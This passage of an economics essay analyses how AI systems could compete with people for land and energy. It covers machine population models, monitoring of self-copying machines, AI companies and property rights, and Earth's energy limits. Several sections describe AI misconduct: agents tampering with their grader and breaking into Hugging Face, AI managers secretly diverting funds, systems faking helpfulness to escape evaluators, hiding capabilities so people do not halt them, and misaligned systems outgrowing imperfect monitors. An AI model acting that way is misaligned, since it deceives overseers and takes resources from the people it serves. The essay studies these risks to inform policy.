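Effective labour is then 30.94 and output is 11.05. The numbers of people and machines must add up to 11.05 and supply 30.94 units of labour, so there are 4.42 people and 6.63 machines. A person's wage is 0.25, which is a quarter of a machine's wage and a quarter of what a person needs. The other 0.75 comes from land rent.

If machines own part of the land and spend their rents on more machines, there are fewer people:

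| | People | Machines | Output | Human wage | People's share of rents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No machines | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.70 | 100% |
| People own everything | 4.42 | 6.63 | 11.05 | 0.25 | 100% |
| Shared ownership | 3 | 15.89 | 18.89 | 0.20 | 42% |
| Shared ownership | 1 | 22.55 | 23.55 | 0.18 | 12% |
| Machines own everything | 0 | 25.40 | 25.40 | 0.18 | 0% |

To sustain the original population of 1, people need 0.82 units of rent on top of their wage of 0.18. That is about 12% of total rents, which are 7.07. If people farmed 12% of the land without machines, they could support a population of only 0.12, an eighth of what they can support by renting it to a machine economy.

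Everyone in the table lives at subsistence because, in the model, the human population grows until income per person falls to that level. If people owned everything but their population stayed at 1, each would receive 3.57 units, more than three times what they need. The frontier is therefore better read as a measure of the resources people command than as a population forecast.

People lose resources to machines in this economy only when the machines acquire land or other scarce inputs. When people own all the land, a machine earns exactly what it needs, so it makes no difference whether people also own the machines or the machines own their own labour and are, in Korinek's phrase, "emancipated but broke".

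### Production by machines for machines

In the last row of the table, there are no people, and the machines produce 25.40 units and use all of them. Korinek therefore rejects the idea that an economy needs human customers. Output collapsed on the island in Imas's parable because the owners had all the fish and coconuts they wanted, but demand does not run out when machines turn every surplus into more machines. Supporting a person would leave less for the machines, since a person adds 0.18 units and needs 1.

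AI systems need not be conscious, or want anything in the human sense, to use resources for themselves. Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, gives computer viruses as an example of programs that absorb resources outside the market. Machines can also trade with each other, at least in simple settings. *AI Agent Economics* (2026) describes experiments in which AI agents had to produce or acquire energy to keep operating. Without being instructed to trade, they exchanged resources, lent each other temporary support and negotiated over opportunities. Because the experimenters had built scarcity into the environment, the results show that AI agents can run a small economy when they have to, but provide little evidence about whether they would start one unprompted.

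People could also lose resources to AI systems even if no system seeks resources for itself. *Some Simple Economics of AGI (2026)* describes agents that pursue measurable targets instead of what people want, and that use more resources as firms deploy more of them. Suppose output rises from 100 to 105 while the agents' own use rises from 20 to 30. The economy has grown by 5%, but what is left for people has fallen from 80 to 75. According to the paper, this process is more likely to end in a sudden breakdown than a slow decline, because unchecked errors build up in systems that depend on each other. The process can happen only if people let their ability to check the agents' work erode.

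Korinek (2019), in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, tries to measure how much of the American economy machines already absorb. In 2018, consumption by people was 68% of output, and investment, which he counts as absorption by machines, was 18%. He thinks the 18% understates the machines' share because firms record much of their AI spending as a running cost. But investment also includes houses and hospitals, which makes the figure too high. Almost all of the machines were used to serve people, so the 18% is spending on serving people and doesn't show that people are losing out.

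### Three ways people might keep their place

Korinek then lets machines go on getting more productive in an economy with many goods. He concludes that the marginal product of human labour and the number of humans both fall towards zero, a result he names the "Law of Iron Population". He allows three exceptions:

- People keep all ownership, and AI systems have no property rights.
- AI systems have no use for any of the fixed inputs that go into what people consume.
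- Human labour is essential for something that AI systems cannot do without.

In the worked example, keeping full ownership protects the size of the human population but not wages. If machine productivity doubles from 4 to 8, the largest sustainable population rises from 4.4 to about 19, while the wage halves from 0.25 to 0.125. The slides do not explain how this fits with a proposition that seems to imply that wages are protected too.

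People also do not need to own all the resources. With machine productivity at 8, a population of 1 can live on 2.4% of the rents, down from 12%, because total rents are much larger. People's rents would keep growing unless they lost about four fifths of their share each time machine productivity doubled. Any constant share, however small, would eventually make them rich in this example, as it does in Hanson's model. The danger is that their share keeps shrinking, which could happen if machines saved more than people or earned higher returns.

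Owning everything might not be enough if people lost control of what the machines produced. In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Ely and Szentes (2024) model an economy in which people own all the firms and a fixed supply of electricity. Each machine's software determines how much of its output goes into new machines, which inherit the same software, and how much into goods for people. If a small error makes one machine devote slightly more output to new machines, and buyers can see exactly how it is programmed, its price falls, firms use it less and its line dies out.

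If buyers have only an imperfect signal of what a machine does, prices cannot stop errors in machines' behavior from spreading. A smaller error gives a machine less of an advantage in multiplying, but it is also harder to detect and harms the buyer less, so the price penalty shrinks much faster than the advantage. When an error is small enough, the advantage always exceeds the penalty, and small errors can accumulate. Ely and Szentes prove that even a slight lack of transparency leaves only one stable outcome, in which machines make only more machines and people consume nothing even though they still own everything.

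Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) suggests that rising costs could stop such machines from multiplying, and that people could write better contracts. Rising costs seem the weaker reply because, in the model, the fixed supply of electricity already makes each extra machine less productive, and this limits the number of machines but doesn't determine which kind takes over. Contracts are more promising because a buyer could insist on inspecting a machine's software or hold the seller liable for its descendants.

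*The Selfish Machine* makes a broader objection. Developers choose which AI systems to copy and can select for obedience, as animal breeders do. Market competition therefore need not favour selfish machines unless AI begins to reproduce without supervision. Copies of software are also almost perfect, so most variation would arise when developers trained a new system, which is also when they test it. These are good reasons to doubt that the drift would start soon, but both assume that people keep selecting and testing the systems.

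Some of what machines need, such as silicon, is of little use to people, but both need land and energy. Suppose a hectare grows $3,000 worth of food a year, but solar panels on it could power machines that earn $30,000. Landowners who want the most money would put up the panels, and food would become more expensive until enough fields went back to growing it. Rich people would hardly notice, but people with little income might no longer be able to afford food.

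*Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence (2019)* cites the role of biofuels in recent famines as a precedent. Cars competed with people for grain because it was used to make fuel. If most growth took place in computing while food stayed scarce, an income that was a tiny share of the economy might buy very little, however large the economy became.

As Korinek words it, this exception holds only if machines use none of the inputs behind human consumption. Machines fail that condition because they need energy, which human consumption also requires. In practice, how much of these inputs machines use matters more than whether they use any, and machines in deserts would compete with farmers far less.

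By definition, AGI would eventually not need human labour. Until then, AI's dependence on people could give them some protection. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models AI systems that rely on people for repairs. Systems that share software or infrastructure can all fail at once, and people choose which to restore. Each system either uses some of its resources to help people or uses them all to multiply. Helping slows a system's growth in normal times but improves its chance of being restored after a failure, so a family of systems does best in the long run if some of its members help.

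In one simulation, a failure occurs in 10% of AI generations, and a system that helps gives up a fifth of its resources. The human population can keep growing however common AI becomes only if at least 32% of systems help. Competition would favour a share of 50% if people always knew which systems had helped. Because people judge this correctly only 80% of the time, it favours a share of 20%, which is too low to meet that threshold.

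The human population therefore falls as AI spreads. With fewer people to repair machines, the next failures shrink the AI population, and the human population recovers until AI spreads again. Lo and Zhao prove that in their model, AI that cannot repair itself never drives the human population to zero. Their formula implies that judging correctly about 86% of the time would have prevented the decline.

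The outcome is much less certain if AI can repair itself. In 1,000 simulations that differed only in when failures struck, AI became helpful enough for lasting human population growth within ten human generations in 52% of cases. These figures are illustrative because nobody knows how often such failures would happen or how strongly AI would affect population growth. The model gives a reason to think that AI's dependence on people for repairs would prevent human extinction, but it has no prices or wages, and people could survive by repairing machines and still be poor. If a few thousand technicians could keep every machine running, that dependence would protect only those technicians.

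### Decline through fewer births

Korinek and Stiglitz describe how the competition might unfold if people could not or did not assert ownership over superintelligent AI. They present this as speculation, in three stages:

1. People whose skills are of little use in an economy full of AI see their incomes fall. Humanity as a whole still gains, because AI is productive and at first mostly uses resources that people do not want. Owners of things AI needs, including programmers and holders of patents, do especially well.
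2. AI systems multiply and compete harder for land and energy. Prices rise until many people can no longer afford them.
3. People cut back until their numbers begin to shrink.

In the last stage, the human population could shrink without anyone starving, if couples decide that, at the prices they face, they cannot give enough children the space, education and prospects they want for them. If women had an average of 1.5 children, against a replacement rate of 2.1, each generation would be about 71% the size of the one before. After five generations, or roughly 150 years, the population would be less than a fifth of its original size.

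Low fertility is not in itself evidence that AI systems' use of resources is reducing births, because birth rates in much of the world fell below replacement while incomes were rising. Better evidence would be births falling most where housing and energy had become least affordable, and recovering when people received more of either.

Low fertility also fits poorly with the Malthusian part of the theory. Malthus argued that a shrinking population leaves more land for each survivor, so incomes recover and the decline stops. The same would happen here if people owned the land, and the survivors and their heirs would be richer, but if machines owned it, the land that people gave up would only make room for more machines.

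The human population would shrink slowly enough to leave time to respond. Machines in Hanson's example multiply more than tenfold in three years, while a human population with 1.5 births per woman takes about 60 years to halve. The people alive at the start would face higher prices and lower wages long before the population was noticeably smaller. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest reserving some land and energy for human use, which a later section examines.

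### Would machines multiply without limit, and are human needs fixed?

In Korinek's example, the fixed supply of land limits the number of machines to 25.40, but how much each machine can do with the resources it needs grows without limit. That growth cannot continue forever, but people would lose their ability to live on wages long before it stopped. When machines own everything, a human wage covers human needs only if machines are less than 0.7 times as productive as people for the same upkeep. If machines are four times as productive, the wage is less than a fifth of what a person needs.

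It is less clear that AI systems would choose to multiply. Korinek and Stiglitz rely on the argument that more resources and a better chance of survival make almost any goal easier to achieve, so a sufficiently intelligent system would seek both. That is a reason to expect the system to accumulate resources, but it could spend them on telescopes as easily as on copies of itself. Spending them on telescopes would not help people without land, except that fewer machines would mean less competition for jobs. The reader who wrote to Hanson in 1998 wondered whether an intelligent machine would object to seeing thousands of copies of itself, but conceded that one machine willing to be copied would be enough.

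Human needs could rise or fall. Korinek and Stiglitz observe that technology has done little to reduce what a person needs, whereas the computing power that a dollar buys has doubled roughly every two years. AI might reduce those needs by finding ways to grow food or heat homes with much less energy. If a person in the worked example needed only half a unit, a population of 1 could live on about 4% of the rents instead of 12%. The wage would still cover only about a third of that need.

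But if subsistence means the income at which couples choose to have enough children to replace themselves, it may rise as people become used to larger homes and longer schooling. A country could then be richer than any in history and still have too few births to maintain its population.

People might also raise their own productivity by enhancing their bodies and minds. Korinek and Stiglitz expect the rich to do so first. They compare this with health care, since life expectancy in the richest countries is about two thirds longer than in the poorest. Enhanced people could eventually become so much more productive than others that they would be, in economic terms, a separate species. Anyone who could not afford the technology would then compete with both them and machines for land and energy.

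## How AI systems could come to own or control resources

In Korinek's worked example, people lose resources to machines only when the machines acquire land or other scarce inputs. Legal ownership is only one way to acquire them. If a solar farm powers a data centre, an AI system could own the farm, have delegated control of it as manager for the pension fund that owns it, or use some of its electricity for unwanted work that nobody checks. People may lose the same amount of electricity in each case, but their remedies differ. A pension fund can dismiss its manager, and an owner who notices unwanted use can stop it. If an AI system holds the legal title, people have to buy the electricity or change the law.

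### What the law allows

AI systems do not yet have a legal identity of their own, but Delaware, which has more than a million registered businesses, is considering something close to one. *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026) describes a proposed "artificial intelligence company" that an AI agent would run day to day. At the agent's direction, the company could hold and sell property, take on obligations, and sue in its own name. The agent would therefore control property without owning it. Each company would operate in a supervised test programme and have a single human or corporate member. If the final rules let one such company be the member of another, a company might have no human member, even indirectly.

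Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies was written by the state official who would run the programme and the head of the firm that is building it. On 26 October, the chairman of the House Oversight Committee asked Delaware's governor for documents about the plan (TechSpot, *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies*, 2026). The plan was still a proposal on 19 November, when Quinn called transparency the big open question (*Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, 2026). By contrast, a Kentucky legislator's bill would confirm that AI cannot be a person or a shield from criminal liability (James, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, 2026).

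Delegated control may not need a new law. Stan cites a 2023 paper in *Science* that argued several states have no clear legal barrier to a company run by AI. One of the paper's authors also co-wrote the Delaware plan.

Limited liability makes such companies risky for everyone else. Suppose an owner splits $1 million among a hundred AI companies with $10,000 each. If one of them causes $500,000 of damage, its victims can recover only 2% of their loss, and the other 99 companies keep operating. The economist Claudio Zucca, in an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), points out that AI companies cost almost nothing to create, so such splitting is easy. Many would also run on the same model, so one defect could make them all cause harm at once.

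### Lawful and unlawful routes

People could give AI systems property or the right to keep what they earn. The right to keep earnings may be worth little by itself, because competition leaves free machines in Hanson's model with nothing to save. To build up wealth, an AI system would need a gift or something its rivals could not copy, such as a secret skill or land it bought early.

AI systems that start with a small share of capital could come to own much of it if they save a larger fraction of their returns than people do. Suppose they own 0.1% of all capital, capital returns 10% a year, and people save half of their returns. If AI systems also save half, their share stays at 0.1%. If they save 90%, they own half of all capital after about 185 years. With a return of 30%, this takes about 70 years. People would by then own more than 16,000 times as much capital as at the start, if nothing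 had run short, so they would lose out only on things that capital cannot produce more of, such as land.

AI managers could get there faster because they would start with other people's money. An agent can keep part of the gains when the principal cannot see everything it does, which economists call a principal–agent problem. For example, a fund might earn 10% a year while its owners spend 4% of the fund and its AI manager diverts another 0.5% into an account that the manager controls and never spends. The owners see a return of 9.5% and cannot tell the missing half point from bad luck. After 55 years, the manager's account is as large as the owners' fund. Comparing managers would expose the theft if they were independent, but not if every manager were a copy of the same model and took the same cut.

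Companies could also accumulate compute for themselves. A company that earns 30% a year and reinvests everything is 190 times as large after 20 years. Its shareholders are rich on paper, and any one of them can sell, but people as a group can consume only the goods and services that companies produce for them. If shareholders have too few votes to demand a dividend, they own the company but, as a group, get nothing from it. Whether an AI system or a human executive decides to keep reinvesting then makes little difference to their consumption.

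AI systems could also take resources illegally. Lo and Zhao cite a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which roughly 1,200 agents spent much of their effort on understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 of them helped break into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The case is good evidence that agents can break into computers, but much weaker evidence that they would try to keep control of them. Stolen compute is also hard to keep because the owner of the building can cut the power.

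### Work that nobody checks

Nobody needs to steal anything for people to lose resources. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* defines the loss from unchecked agents as

resource leak = (1 − alignment) × (1 − share of agent work that people can verify) × agent work

Alignment here runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely agents follow what people want. The leak competes with human consumption and with investment for the same output:

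growth of capital = output − human consumption − resource leak − depreciation

Suppose agents do 100 units of work, people can verify 60 of them, and alignment is 0.9. The leak is a tenth of the other 40 units, or 4. If agent work then quadruples to 400 units and people can still verify only 60, the leak is a tenth of 340 units, or 34, which is more than eight times as large.

Firms may accept this because much of the damage falls on others. A firm will skip a $100 check that would prevent $300 of expected damage if it bears only $50 of that damage. Using AI to check AI is cheaper but may catch few additional errors. Two independent checkers that each miss 10% of errors together miss 1%, but two copies of one model may miss the same 10%.

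The formula probably overstates the everyday loss because it subtracts all misdirected work from output as waste, yet a program with a hidden flaw can be useful for years. The damage may then come all at once. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* gives the example of Zillow, an American property company whose pricing algorithm systematically overvalued houses until the company's home-buying business collapsed in 2021. The algorithm controlled a great deal of money without having any goal of acquiring it.

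Whether the leak counts as a loss also depends on whose welfare matters. On what the paper calls the "parasite" view, AI systems are tools and everything they use for themselves is waste. On the "successor" view, they are humanity's descendants and the leak is their consumption. People without property would be equally poor either way.

### How self-copying machines spread

In Ely and Szentes's model from the previous section, machines that make too many copies of themselves die out if buyers can read their software perfectly. An aligned machine makes one copy to replace itself and otherwise produces goods for people.

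In the more realistic case, buyers see only a noisy count of how many copies a machine's maker produced. Suppose they scrap every machine whose count is too high to have come from an aligned maker. Then

growth per generation = copies made × probability that the count looks normal

The table assumes that the count can be wrong by up to 0.1 copies in either direction, with small errors more likely than large ones.

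| Copies made | Chance that buyers notice | Surviving copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1.005 | 0.1% | 1.004 |
| 1.01 | 0.5% | 1.005 |
| 1.02 | 2% | just under 1 |
| 1.05 | 12.5% | 0.92 |

Machines that make far too many copies die out, but those that make slightly too many spread. Making the count ten times as precise would lower the limit to about 0.02% extra copies, but machines below that limit could still spread. This is why Ely and Szentes find that monitoring has to be perfect.

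Their theorem establishes where the economy ends up, but not how soon it gets there. In the example, the fastest-spreading machines gain about 0.5% per generation. Starting from one in a million, they need about 2,800 generations to equal the aligned machines. If a generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which Lo and Zhao put at three months to a year, that takes 700 to 2,800 years. Software that copied itself every hour would need about four months. Slow, supervised copying therefore delays the outcome considerably, even with imperfect monitoring.

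### When competition among AI systems protects people

Competition can also work in people's favour, provided that AI systems need something from them. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models people and AI as two parties dividing a fixed stock of resources. Mutualism, a term from biology, is a relationship that leaves both partners better off than they would be alone. Suppose AI has made resources so productive that people need only 10% of them to live as well as they did before AI. An AI that maximises only its own output will give people at most what their cooperation adds. Mutualism is therefore possible if the AI would lose 30% of its output without people, but not if it would lose only 5%, however capable it is.

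Rival AI systems bidding for human help would raise the human share to 30% in the first case but only to 5% in the second. Competition can raise the price of what people supply, but it can't make AI systems need it. When several groups of people can supply the same thing, they undercut one another until each gets only what it would have had with no deal. A group that controls something irreplaceable, such as the supply of chips, can still bargain, and everyone else then depends on how that group treats them.

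A second kind of leverage is the ability to do damage. If people add only 5% to the AI's output but could destroy another 8%, their leverage would rise to 13%, enough to secure the 10% they need. The AI would still do better without them. The threat weakens if AI output grows faster than the damage people can do.

Once people have neither kind of leverage, they depend on AI systems caring about them, and selection may favor systems that don't. Suppose aligned systems leave 10% of resources to people and misaligned ones leave nothing. The misaligned systems grow faster unless they expect to lose at least 10% to punishment. If monitors catch 40% of them and confiscate half of what those systems own, the expected loss is 20% and the aligned systems are not displaced. If monitors catch only 15%, the expected loss is 7.5% and the misaligned systems take over. When the monitors are themselves AI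 systems from the same population, even the 40% rate protects people only until half of that population is misaligned.

Mohseni assumes, without showing, that AI will come to need people less and that the losses they can impose on it will shrink relative to its output. The model also has a fixed stock of resources, so every unit left to people is a loss to the AI, which is more realistic for land than for desert sunlight.

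Lo and Zhao reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. In their model, people protect themselves by repairing helpful AI systems first after a failure. Suppose failures strike in 2% of AI generations and helping uses up 10% of a system's resources. Selection then favours systems that don't help at all once AI systems can do about a fifth as much repair as people do, however well people choose which systems to repair. Growth in the number of AI systems can have the same effect, because it leaves less human repair work for each system. People may also stop judging AI behaviour, because the effort falls on those who judge while everyone shares the benefit.

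Harsher punishment for selfish systems can favor systems that fake helpfulness. In one example, helping reduces a system's growth by 10%, faking helpfulness reduces it by 15%, and evaluators misjudge a tenth of honest systems. Systems that really help grow fastest only if the penalty for selfish systems is between about 12% and 56% of their growth. Above that range, fakes grow fastest, because evaluators sometimes punish helpful systems by mistake and never catch the fakes.

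### Would property rights help?

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that AI systems should have the right to make contracts and hold property, because this would let people and AI trade repeatedly. Each side would then risk losing future gains if it cheated. Barnett, as cited by Mohseni, adds that an AI that no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them.

Property rights could slow crowding too. An AI system that respects them has to buy its land and power, and as these become scarce, each new copy costs more to run. Copying stops when another copy would earn less than it costs. Human landowners would collect the higher prices and could grow richer even as their share of world wealth fell. This is a strong reason to expect property rights to protect people who own land or shares. They would not protect tenants, who would pay the higher prices, and whoever creates a new AI system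 would not have to compensate them.

Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, call AI personhood unjustified and disastrous. They argue that human-like rights require consciousness, which they think current systems probably lack, and they want natural persons to stay in control. But an AI system that cannot legally own resources can still control them on someone's behalf or use them without oversight, and it has less to lose by breaking the law.

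The cases for and against AI property rights both depend on enforcement. Supporters must assume that courts can still bind AI systems once those systems gain little from trading with people. Salib and Goldstein set aside the most capable systems, which "may simply not need anything from humans". AI systems might uphold property law because they rely on it among themselves, but past societies have protected property within one group while seizing it from another. Opponents must assume that governments can detect AI systems acting through human fronts or foreign companies, and that people will keep checking the managers they employ. If AI systems enforce the rules, both cases also depend on what those systems care about.

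In Mohseni's model, a binding promise about future shares can leave both sides better off than halting AI development. People are most likely to get such a promise while they can still halt development. They may not know when that time is running out, because even a well-meaning system has a reason to hide what it can do if people would stop any system they knew to be highly capable.

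## How close the physical limits are

Shortages of chip factories and grid connections can end within years, but minerals can stay scarce for decades. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) lists enough uranium for 181 years at the present rate of use. If use grew by 10% a year, that uranium would last only about 31 years. But it would become expensive long before it ran out, and power companies could switch to solar power, much as builders of power lines can use aluminium instead of copper.

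Land and sunlight have no such replacement, and investment can add little to the supply of either on Earth. There is far more matter and energy beyond Earth, but nobody yet knows what it would cost to use. Machines could therefore crowd people out within decades or only after millennia, depending on how soon they would need most of Earth's land and sunlight.

### Energy use compared with sunlight

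The world used just over 600 exajoules (billion billion joules) of energy in 2025, 1.7% more than the year before, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026). That is an average of 19 terawatts (TW), or 19 trillion watts. Sunlight reaches the top of the atmosphere at an average of 340 watts per square metre, according to NASA Earth Observatory's *Earth's Energy Budget*, which comes to about 173,000 TW over the whole planet. People therefore use about 0.011% as much energy as the Earth receives from the sun.

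Korinek and Stiglitz put this share at about 0.1%, which is roughly nine times too high. Penn State's *Solar Energy Potential and Utilization* gets nearly the same figure because it counts only the sunlight on land suitable for solar panels, which leaves out oceans, forests and ice. The error matters less if growth is fast, since ninefold growth takes 89 years at 2.5% a year but only 8 years at 30%.

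The time it takes to reach any limit is

years = ln(limit ÷ present use) ÷ ln(1 + growth rate)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Energy use has grown sixfold in 75 years, or by 2.4% a year, so the 2.5% column below roughly continues the past.

| Limit | Multiple of 2025 energy use | Years at 2.5% | Years at 10% | Years at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practical solar power, low estimate | 1.8 | 24 | 6 | 2 |
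| Practical solar power, high estimate | 12 | 101 | 26 | 9 |
| Solar farms as large as all farmland | 19 | 120 | 31 | 11 |
| Waste heat warms the Earth by 1°C | 89 | 182 | 47 | 17 |
| Waste heat warms the Earth by 6°C | 550 | 255 | 66 | 24 |
| All sunlight reaching the Earth | 9,100 | 369 | 96 | 35 |

Human energy use would match all the sunlight reaching the Earth after only 13 more doublings. A doubling takes 28 years at 2.5% annual growth and less than three years at 30%.

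The low estimate of practical solar power comes from a 2020 study described in *Constraints on Terrestrial Solar*, which allows for competing uses of land and for the energy needed to build the panels. The high estimate comes from Perez and Perez (2022), who also allow for land use and think solar could meet demand 27 times over if everything ran on electricity. Researchers also disagree about how much power a solar farm yields per hectare. De Castro argues in *Global Solar Electric Potential* that the yield is 4 to 10 times lower than most published studies report.

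The farmland row uses the figure of 15 square kilometres per terawatt-hour a year that *Energy Sprawl Is the Largest Driver of Land Use Change in United States* gives for solar farms. At that rate, solar farms supplying as much energy as the world uses now would need about 5% as much land as farming. The present energy system uses far less land than that. Lovering, Swain and colleagues (2022) estimate in *Land-use intensity of electricity production and tomorrow's energy landscape* that it occupies 0.4% of ice-free land, compared with 30 to 38% for farming.

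### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, which the Earth can lose only by radiating it into space. To radiate more, the planet has to be warmer. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, work out how much warmer. For the Earth, with an average surface temperature of 288 kelvin (15°C), their formula becomes

warming = 288 × [(1 + waste heat ÷ 238)^(1/4) − 1]

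The Earth absorbs 238 watts of sunlight per square metre. Waste heat is now about 0.04 watts per square metre, which warms the planet by roughly a hundredth of a degree. The effect of the greenhouse gases people have added is almost 70 times as large.

This would change if energy use kept growing. Balbi and Lingam cite research suggesting that a rapid warming of 6°C could cause biodiversity to collapse worldwide, and that at about 42°C the Earth would start losing its oceans. Their formula probably places these limits slightly too far in the future. For one regional case it gives 0.36°C of warming, while detailed climate simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54°C. If growth were fast, even a large error would shift the dates by only a few years.

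Fusion would not remove the limit, because it also produces waste heat. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that the oceans hold 15.8 trillion EJ of deuterium, a form of hydrogen that fusion plants could burn. That would last 25 billion years at today's rate of energy use, but the Earth would overheat just as quickly with fusion as with any other fuel.

Solar power is better in this respect, but it can still add heat because panels are often darker than the ground they cover. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) is therefore not quite right to call it thermodynamically safe on the grounds that it only redirects energy that was arriving anyway. Suppose 100 units of sunlight fall on desert that reflects 30 of them. Black panels absorb all 100 and turn 20 into electricity, which later becomes heat as well. The panels therefore add 30 units of heat, or 1.5 for each unit of electricity.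 A coal plant that loses two thirds of its energy adds 3 units of heat for each unit of electricity.

### A forecast of limits within a lifetime

Nachtrieb works at MIT's business school and Smith at Blue Origin, a rocket company with an interest in moving industry into space. Their paper, published in April 2026, assumes that energy use outside AI grows by 2% a year and AI's energy use by 15%, the rate at which data centres' demand has grown over the past five years. If energy use started at 633 EJ a year and grew by 15% annually, after 61 years it would match all the sunlight reaching the Earth, and after 67 years its waste heat would bring the planet's surface to the boiling point of water.

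The mathematics is sound, but these dates assume that all the world's energy use grows by 15% a year. Data centres used only about 0.3% of that energy in 2025. If only their use grew by 15% a year and the rest by 2%, energy use would match the sunlight after about 100 years instead of 61. Nachtrieb and Smith separate the two in a simulation, but they let supply grow until deuterium runs out in 2200, decades after waste heat would have boiled the oceans.

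The boiling date has a smaller error. The 67-year result implies a starting temperature of −18°C, which is the Earth's temperature as seen from space, instead of the 15°C at its surface. Correcting this gives 62 years. People would be in serious trouble long before water boiled. With the same 15% growth, the Earth would reach Balbi and Lingam's 6°C limit after 42 years.

A more basic weakness is that the model fixes both growth rates in advance, so nothing in it can slow them. Nachtrieb and Smith mention several things that might, including expensive electricity, more efficient hardware and a shortage of training data. Clamons extrapolates solar power in the same way in *The Sunlight Budget of Earth*. If it kept growing at its current rate, by about 2070 panels would absorb more light than the whole Earth receives, so he concludes that growth will probably level off. Nachtrieb and Smith's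 paper convincingly shows that 15% growth in energy use cannot last much more than a century on Earth, but it gives little reason to expect growth to last that long.

### Feeding a person and running a machine

Machines would compete with people for land well before they used most of the world's sunlight, and the outcome would depend on how much each needs. In energy alone, a person needs less than a single modern AI chip. The human body runs on about 100 watts, 20 of them for the brain, while the chip draws over 1,000.

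People seem to need a lot of land for their energy, because they get it from plants. A reviewer of Clamons's article notes that solar panels produce useful work from sunlight about 100 times as efficiently as plants do. Farming took up 4,800 million hectares in 2023, including about 1,600 million of cropland, according to FAO's *Land statistics 2001–2023* (2025). That is 6,000 square metres of farmland per person, including 2,000 of cropland. If everyone ate only plants, farmland per person might fall by three quarters, to about 1,500 square metres.

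How much land a machine needs depends mostly on how many chips it takes to do a person's work. Restrepo's range for the brain's computing power corresponds to between 1 and 1,000 chips. The table assumes each chip draws one kilowatt all year, and it leaves out cooling, manufacturing and robots' motors.

| Chips that match one person | Power | Land for solar farm | Land for nuclear plant and its fuel |
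|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 kW | 130 m² | 1 m² |
| 10 | 10 kW | 1,300 m² | 11 m² |
| 100 | 100 kW | 13,000 m² | 110 m² |
| 1,000 | 1,000 kW | 130,000 m² | 1,100 m² |

The land a machine needs depends on how many chips it takes to match a person. At the low end, solar panels on the farmland that feeds one person could power 46 machines, each doing that person's job. At the high end, one solar-powered machine needs more than 20 times as much land as the person. Machines can also work around the clock, over four times the hours of a full-time job. Counting those extra hours, people and solar-powered machines need equal amounts of land per hour of work when it takes about 200 chips to match a person.

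The land needed depends almost as much on the source of power as on the number of chips. Lovering and colleagues' figures imply that a chip powered by burning wood grown for the purpose would need about 5,000 square metres, nearly as much as a person. If solar farms performed as poorly as de Castro's lowest estimates, the 130 square metres would rise to as much as 1,300. Better chips and software would lower all these figures.

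### How far efficiency and space could stretch the limits

Output can grow faster than energy use. Over the past 75 years, the world economy has grown 14-fold while its energy use has grown sixfold, so output per unit of energy has risen by about 1.1% a year. At that rate of improvement, an economy growing by 30% a year would still need over 28% more energy each year. If efficiency improved by 25% a year, energy use would grow by only 4% a year, and the 6°C limit would be about 160 years away instead of 24.

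Physics limits how long computing could improve at that pace. Landauer's principle sets a minimum amount of energy for erasing one bit of information. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second on one kilowatt uses about 350 million times this minimum for each operation. Its efficiency could improve by 25% a year for another 88 years before reaching the limit if each operation erases one bit, or 57 years if each erases a thousand. Computers that avoid erasing bits could in principle use even less energy, but growing food and making steel would still require energy.

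Efficiency gains may also ease the physical limit more than they help people. Zhu and Zhu expect AI to save more energy at first than it uses, for example by finding better routes for cargo ships, and then to use more than it saves as cheaper computing increases demand. Their curves aren't based on data, but the second part makes economic sense. If a hectare of solar panels can run twice as many machines, the machines' owners may be willing to pay more rent for the land, and farmers would have to match that rent to use it.

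Space offers much more energy. The sun emits 2.2 billion times as much light as reaches the Earth, and an economy that could use all of it could grow for another 870 years at 2.5% a year, or another 82 years at 30%. Data centres in orbit would also keep their waste heat away from the Earth, but they would have to radiate all of it, because a vacuum carries no heat away. A panel at 27°C radiates about 460 watts from each square metre of surface, so a one-gigawatt data centre needs at least a square kilometre of two-sided panels.

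The cost of computing in orbit would also cap what machine owners would pay for land on Earth, though perhaps not low enough to help farmers. Suppose electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour in orbit and 3 cents from panels on the ground, before land rent. A hectare of panels yields about 670,000 kilowatt-hours a year, so machine owners would pay up to $47,000 a year for the land before orbit became cheaper. In the earlier example, the same hectare grew $3,000 worth of food. Farmers could outbid machine owners for it only if the difference in electricity costs fell below half a cent per kilowatt-hour.

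Expansion to other stars would not allow steady growth forever either, because nothing travels faster than light. By Nachtrieb and Smith's formula, a civilisation spreading in all directions at the speed of light could grow by at most 15% a year once its radius reached 20 light years, and by at most 1% a year at 300 light years.

### Decades or millennia?

Korinek and Stiglitz suggest that AI might remove one resource constraint after another, much as people seem to have avoided running out of fossil fuels. Barnett argues in an essay for Epoch AI that innovation must eventually end and that some essential inputs will still be scarce when it does. Both can be right, because they are describing different periods. In Barnett's scenario, food becomes unaffordable when land is scarce across the whole solar system. For machines to use all the sun's light by 2125, the date of his longer forecast,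 energy use would have to grow by 36% a year for a century. His forecast is easier to believe if moving into space stays expensive, so that the shortage arises on Earth.

If energy use keeps growing at about its past rate, the limits on Earth are mostly one to four centuries away. Growth would have to slow to about 0.6% a year for the 6°C limit to be a thousand years away. Subsistence pressure within decades requires something like the explosive growth described earlier, with energy use exploding along with output. In that case, solar farms could cover an area equal to all farmland as soon as 11 years after the explosion starts.

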